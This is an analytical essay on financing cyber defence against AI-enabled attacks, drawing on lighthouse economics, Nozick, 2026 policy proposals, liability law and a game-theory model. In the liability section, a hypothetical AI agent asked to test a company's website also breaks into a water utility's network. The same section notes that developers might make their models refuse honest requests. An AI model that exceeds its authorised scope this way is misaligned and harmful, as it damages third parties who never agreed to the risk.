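Private buyers could plausibly stop supporting public services. London's fire insurers wanted a public brigade, but that was because their own brigade also protected buildings they didn't insure. A wealthy family whose security firm monitors only the family's phones has no such reason to want public protection.

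### Lighthouses and protection agencies

Economists from John Stuart Mill to Paul Samuelson used the lighthouse as an example of a service that governments have to provide, because a passing ship can use the light without paying. Ronald Coase's *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974) reports that private owners ran 22 of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales in 1820. The owners' income came from tolls that agents, often customs officers, collected from ships in port. Ships that called at an English port couldn't easily avoid the toll, but foreign ships sailing past to other countries paid nothing.

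Coase also thought tolls had an advantage over general taxation. Shipowners who pay for lighthouses complain about waste and ask for lights where ships need them, whereas most taxpayers never notice the cost. This is one of the best arguments for charging users of cyber defence too. A hospital that pays for monitoring will probably cancel it if the alerts are useless, but it may stay enrolled in a free service it ignores.

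Later writers disputed how private the lighthouses were. In *The Lessons of the Lighthouse* (1993), David Van Zandt pointed out that owners depended on the Crown, which granted them the right to collect tolls, set the amount and enforced payment. Élodie Bertrand made a similar argument in *The Coasean Analysis of Lighthouse Financing* (2006) and added that the private lights were expensive. After complaints about the tolls, Parliament passed a law in 1836 that put the remaining private lighthouses under Trinity House, the chartered body that ran the others. The lighthouses did not operate in a free market, as Coase's critics argue, but their history shows that private firms can produce a service open to everyone if the state makes most users pay.

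Website owners could pay a small fee when they renew their domain names, much as ships pay fees at a port. More than 350 million names are registered, so a charge of one cent each would raise at least $3.5 million a year, about five times what the PHP Foundation received in 2024. The organisation that coordinates domain names already collects a small yearly fee on addresses such as those ending in .com. Agreeing on which software projects deserve the money would be harder than collecting it.

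Robert Nozick defended a much smaller role for the state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He compared taxing earnings to forced labour, so in his view a tax that makes one person pay for another's protection needs a very strong justification. If people buy their own protection, those who fear crime more can buy more of it, and those who would rather keep the money and accept the risk can do so.

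Nozick concluded that the main protection agency would end up protecting people who had not joined it. He imagines a place without a government, where people hire agencies to protect them and settle disputes. Because clients want the agency most likely to win, one becomes dominant in each area. A few independent people still enforce their own rights, and they may punish the wrong person, so the agency forbids them to use unreliable methods against its clients. The ban leaves them less able to defend themselves, and Nozick thinks the clients therefore owe them compensation. The cheapest way to compensate them is to have the agency protect them too.

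The agency has to protect an independent person only in conflicts with its own clients, and it may charge whatever that person would have spent on self-defence. So independent people still have a good reason to become full clients.

Many countries today similarly forbid the victim of a cyberattack to break into the attacker's computer. The ban is sensible, because attackers often work through innocent people's machines. By Nozick's reasoning, a state that imposes this ban might owe victims some protection in return, but the amount would depend on what the ban took from them. A large bank might have been quite good at hacking back, while a water utility with one technician could never have done it, so the state would owe the utility almost nothing. Under Shue's argument, the utility's customers would have the stronger claim, because the strength of a claim depends on what people need.

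### The 2026 proposals for AI-enabled attacks

Fortune's video *Why the Wealthy Are Hiring “Cyber Bodyguards”* (2025) described the rise of "concierge cybersecurity" for rich people. In *The Rich Have Cyber Bodyguards*, Blakeley (2026) argued that the poor face the greatest risk from escalating cyberattacks, because large organisations can afford both security and the losses when it fails.

Blakeley is right that the amount stolen is a poor measure of harm. A £4,000 scam takes 80% of the savings of someone who has £5,000, but less than 1% of the savings of someone who has £500,000. People with little money also have less for criminals to take, so the total stolen from them can make them look safer than they are.

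The claim in the article's subheading that governments and corporations spend billions "defending only themselves" goes too far. In November 2026 an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions forced it to take down its online systems for pensions and benefits. As Blakeley points out, civil servants aren't the ones who suffer when this happens. But that means money spent on the department's security protects claimants, many of whom are poor.

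In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Georgetown University researchers Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn argue that cuts to CISA left a gap that Anthropic and OpenAI have partly filled. They see this as the government's work and object to AI companies doing it. The companies have some reason to help, since they want good publicity and rely on the same open-source software as everyone else. But their aim is to limit their own liability and embarrassment, which may not lead them to protect a small town whose problems never make the news.

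Ji and Lohn want the government to remain the central source of information about threats and to keep responsibility for response and recovery. The case for central information is convincing because every organisation can use the same warning. Their claim about response is harder to accept, because companies already hire private firms for most of the hands-on work after a break-in, and the government would struggle to replace them. The government could still decide which victims need help first and pay for those that can't afford it.

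*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that restricting AI models gives only temporary protection, noting that freely downloadable models have tended to trail the best ones by about eight months. It calls for a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The programme would choose which defenders to help first, turn AI models into tools that work in a hospital or water plant, and send engineers to install them.

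One argument against leaving protection to the market is that small, varied customers are expensive to serve. Suppose a tool for water utilities costs $20 million to develop and a company expects 2,000 utilities to buy it. The company would have to charge each one $10,000 to recover that cost. Many would drop out at that price, and the company would have to charge the rest more. If the government paid the $20 million, the tool could go to all 50,000 American water systems for $400 each, plus installation. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching software flaws in hospitals.

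A government can also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, as in the advance market commitment for vaccines. The standard has to require that a utility with one technician can run the tool. Otherwise companies may build effective tools that only a well-staffed federal agency can use.

In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro (2026) put more emphasis on working with AI developers. They propose joint testing, sharing threat intelligence and a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits for using AI models to find and repair flaws. They don't specify who would provide the matching money. If AI developers did, the programme could fund $1 billion of this work. But if recipients had to, a utility would need to spend $10,000 of its own money to get $10,000 of federal credit, and the utilities with the least money would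 get nothing. A one-time programme also leaves open who would pay for the work in later years.

These proposals differ mainly on who should coordinate protection and how much help the weakest organisations need beyond access to a model. They disagree less about who should produce the tools than the debate over public and private protection suggests. Ji and Lohn accept that AI companies should help, Ee and Kraprayoon would rely on security vendors and AI developers, and Kertai and Castro want more federal money.

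### Comparing the payers

| Payer | Who gets protection | Incentive | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | Those who pay | Sellers have to satisfy customers | People who lack money or underestimate the risk go without |
| Taxpayers | Everyone the government includes | Government can count benefits to everyone | Budgets change, and money may arrive late |
| AI developers, through a levy | Whoever the fund supports | Little reason to make models safer at a flat rate | Some foreign developers may not pay |
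| AI developers, through liability | Victims who can prove their case, and people spared by safer models | Developers try to prevent harms that could reach court | Many harms are hard to trace |
| Software makers and platforms, through a duty | Their users | Companies do what the rule requires | Rules go out of date, and volunteers can't bear the cost |
| Insurers | Policyholders, and sometimes others nearby | Insurers try to reduce claims | One flaw can cause claims everywhere at once |
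| Donors | Whoever the donors choose | Recipients try to keep donors happy | Donors can stop giving |

The payer named in the table may pass the cost on to others. A software maker can raise its prices, and an AI developer can pass a levy on to its customers. This may be acceptable, because it can spread the cost over many people who benefit.

A levy on AI developers could raise useful amounts at a low rate. If developers earned $100 billion a year from American customers, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, enough to give every community water system 40 hours of a contractor's time. A flat levy would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one, so it would do little to make models safer. The government could charge less to developers that pass independent tests, but it would need tests that predict real harm. Developers could respond to a levy by cutting back the help they now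 give voluntarily, just as London's insurers could threaten to withdraw when Parliament set their levy in 1865.

A legal duty to fix a product works best when it falls on a company that already controls that product. Microsoft, for example, can repair Windows far better than anyone else can. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, will require manufacturers to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The same duty would make little sense for the volunteers who maintain PHP, who might stop publishing their work if it exposed them to fines. It would make more sense to place the duty on companies that sell products built on PHP, since they earn money from it and could pay for repairs.

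Insurers have a good reason to prevent losses, but a single flaw can hit many cyber insurance customers at once, which rarely happens with ordinary fire insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss this year. It expects to pay $10 million, and if the losses are independent, the total will almost certainly stay below $15 million. If instead there is a 1% chance that one flaw hits every firm at once, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer could have to pay $1 billion. It may respond by excluding such events, which would leave policyholders uncovered when they most need help.

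### Liability in the SAFE AI Act draft

In November 2026 three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI models. It includes civil penalties for violations and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Penalties can deter developers, but the money normally goes to the government rather than to victims.

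The later discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A third party is anyone outside the arrangement between the developer and its customer. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to test the company's website, and the agent also breaks into a water utility's network. The utility never agreed to the developer's terms and had no chance to negotiate over the risk. Liability would give the developer a reason to consider the utility's losses when deciding how carefully to restrain the agent.

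The provision would less clearly help with crimes that people commit using AI. When a scammer clones a daughter's voice, the model does what its user intended, even though the developer didn't want it used that way. If "unintended" refers to the user's intentions, the father in Leeds would have no claim under this provision. If it refers to the developer's, the provision could cover a very wide range of misuse, and developers might respond by making their models refuse many honest requests.

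Even in the clearer cases, the incentive depends on how many victims can prove what happened. Suppose a developer's agents cause $10 million of harm to outsiders each year, and a $3 million safeguard would halve it. Let q be the share of the harm for which victims win compensation. The safeguard saves the developer q × $5 million, so it is worth buying only when

q × 5 > 3, or q > 60%.

If victims can trace only 40% of the harm to the developer, the $3 million safeguard saves the developer only $2 million, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it. A utility may not know that an AI agent caused its break-in, and the developer holds many of the records that could prove it. A law could require developers to keep records of what their agents do and hand them over in court.

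*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that another House proposal, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A workable liability rule is hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one AI developer's policy blueprint, which accepted liability for severe harms in principle but left out the details. The institute thinks the rest of the blueprint will have force only if policymakers turn this principle into a workable standard.

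The SAFE AI Act draft had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Liability is also slow. A court may award a utility its losses two years after a break-in, but the utility has to restore its systems within days. Even a very good liability law would need to be combined with another way of paying for protection and emergency help.

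### A model of supporting a few trusted defenders

Several of the 2026 proposals would help a limited group first in the hope that others will benefit. In *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) modelled one way this could work.

The model has 100 attackers and 100 defenders. Each attacker decides whether to attack, and each defender chooses strong, expensive protection or weak, cheap protection. Players compare their results with other players' and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating the best choice. A few committed defenders, such as government agencies or security firms, always choose strong protection.

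An attacker's average payoff is

b(1 − p) − c,

where b is the gain from a successful attack, p the chance that the defence works and c the cost of attacking. A defender under attack receives

pB − C − (1 − p)W,

where B is the benefit of staying safe, C the cost of protection and W the loss from a break-in. If nobody attacks, the defender receives B − C. The paper's main example gives these payoffs:

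| Payoff | Strong protection | Weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, from attacking | −0.508 | 0.300 |
| Defender, under attack | 0.1654 | 0.1875 |
| Defender, if nobody attacks | 0.340 | 0.350 |

Weak protection is slightly better for each defender whatever the attackers do, so defenders gradually adopt it and attacks continue. If all defenders had strong protection, attacking would lose money and attacks would stop. Each defender would then receive a payoff of 0.340 instead of 0.1875.

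Bashir and colleagues then let a government pay the full cost of strong protection, 0.41, for z committed defenders. This raises the average payoff of strong protection by 0.41 × z/100. Under attack, strong protection starts to look better than weak protection when

0.41 × z/100 > 0.1875 − 0.1654, or z > 5.4.

Six subsidised defenders are therefore enough, which matches the number in the paper. The number is this low only because strong protection was already almost as attractive as weak protection. If strong protection cost 0.51 instead of 0.41, the same calculation would require 24.

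The other defenders also copy strong protection because its average payoff is high, but that average includes a subsidy that only the committed group receives. A utility that copied a subsidised government agency would have to pay the full cost itself. In practice, it might look at the agency's budget and decide not to copy it.

To check that the result didn't depend on one set of numbers, the researchers ran 10,000 games with random values, focusing on those where attackers gained less from attacking a strong defender than a weak one. Subsidising six defenders raised the use of strong protection from 58% to almost 100% and reduced successful attacks by about 34%. Attempted attacks fell by only 8%, so most of the improvement came from attacks failing more often.

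The model leaves out the ways protection most often affects other people. Its attackers can't choose their targets, so protecting one defender can't divert attacks to another. In the main example, attacking a random defender stops being profitable once about 37% of defenders have strong protection, but an attacker who could tell which defenders were weak would still earn 0.300 from each attack on them. Trusted defenders in the model also don't write patches for anyone else. Others benefit mainly by copying them and paying for strong protection themselves, so the model is a poor guide to programmes like Project Glasswing, where outsiders benefit mostly from shared patches.

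The paper's estimate of the subsidy's benefit also leaves out what the subsidy costs. With ten committed defenders, the subsidy raises defenders' average payoff from 0.274 to 0.315, a gain of 0.041. Paying 0.41 for each of the ten costs 4.1, which is also 0.041 when spread over all 100, so the gain disappears once taxpayers' money is included. The model does suggest that a small subsidy can tip a group towards better protection if the members were already close to choosing it. That probably describes some medium-sized companies better than the water utility.

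### Free baseline protection with paid extras

One compromise is to give everyone baseline protection without a separate charge and let companies sell more to those who want it. This would meet much of Shue's demand for a guaranteed minimum while leaving buyers the choice Nozick valued. It works well if protecting one more person costs little and the paid extras don't make the baseline worse.

A software patch easily meets the cost condition. The baseline should include every security patch the maker has already written, even patches for older versions that it sells only to some customers. Companies can still charge for testing a patch on a customer's systems, installing it at night or filtering attacks until the customer is ready to install it, because these services take nothing away from people who use the free patch.

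Selling early notice of a flaw is more dangerous. Suppose each organisation told about a flaw before the patch comes out has a 1% chance of leaking it. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and with 100 it is 63%. Everyone without a patch bears that risk. Early notice should therefore go to organisations that can use it to protect many others, such as a company that filters traffic for thousands of websites, and not simply to whoever pays most.

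Basic payment checks also work better when more people have them. Suppose ten victims send money to the same criminal's account, and a bank's software has a 20% chance of recognising each payment it examines as a scam. If it examines all ten, it has an 89% chance of recognising at least one, compared with 49% if only three of the victims have paid for the check. One warning can be enough to freeze the account and protect the next victim, so a bank that charged extra for basic checks would make them less useful even to the customers who bought them.

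The bank could still sell extra services, such as an alert to a relative before a large payment or a longer delay that the customer chooses in advance. Some customers might instead want to pay for fewer checks and faster transfers. If the bank had to refund them after a scam, other customers would help pay for that convenience. Customers who choose the faster service could reasonably give up part of the refund, provided that a criminal can't talk them into switching to the faster service during a call.

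Private response teams are the hardest case because skilled people can't help everyone at once. Suppose a region has 20 responders, each able to deal with one break-in a week, and a flaw like PHP2Shell leads to 100 break-ins on the same day. The 15 victims with retainers get help in the first week, along with five others. The remaining 80 have to wait, some until the fifth week. If the responders choose the most profitable jobs first, a water utility could easily be among the last.

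Responders cannot give every victim a free response in that first week, so the baseline has to offer less. All 100 victims could get immediate advice on which machines to disconnect and what evidence to keep, because one analyst can give the same advice to many people. The government could also reserve five of the responders for hospitals, utilities and other essential services. The other 15 could reach every client with a retainer that week, unless more than 15 clients had retainers.

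Five reserved responders would cost $750,000 a year, at $150,000 each. In quiet weeks they could help small organisations install updates and test their backups, which would make later emergencies less likely. If the government hires the five away from local security firms, the region still has 20 responders and the last victims still wait until the fifth week for help. If it trains five new responders, all 100 victims can have help by the end of the fourth week.
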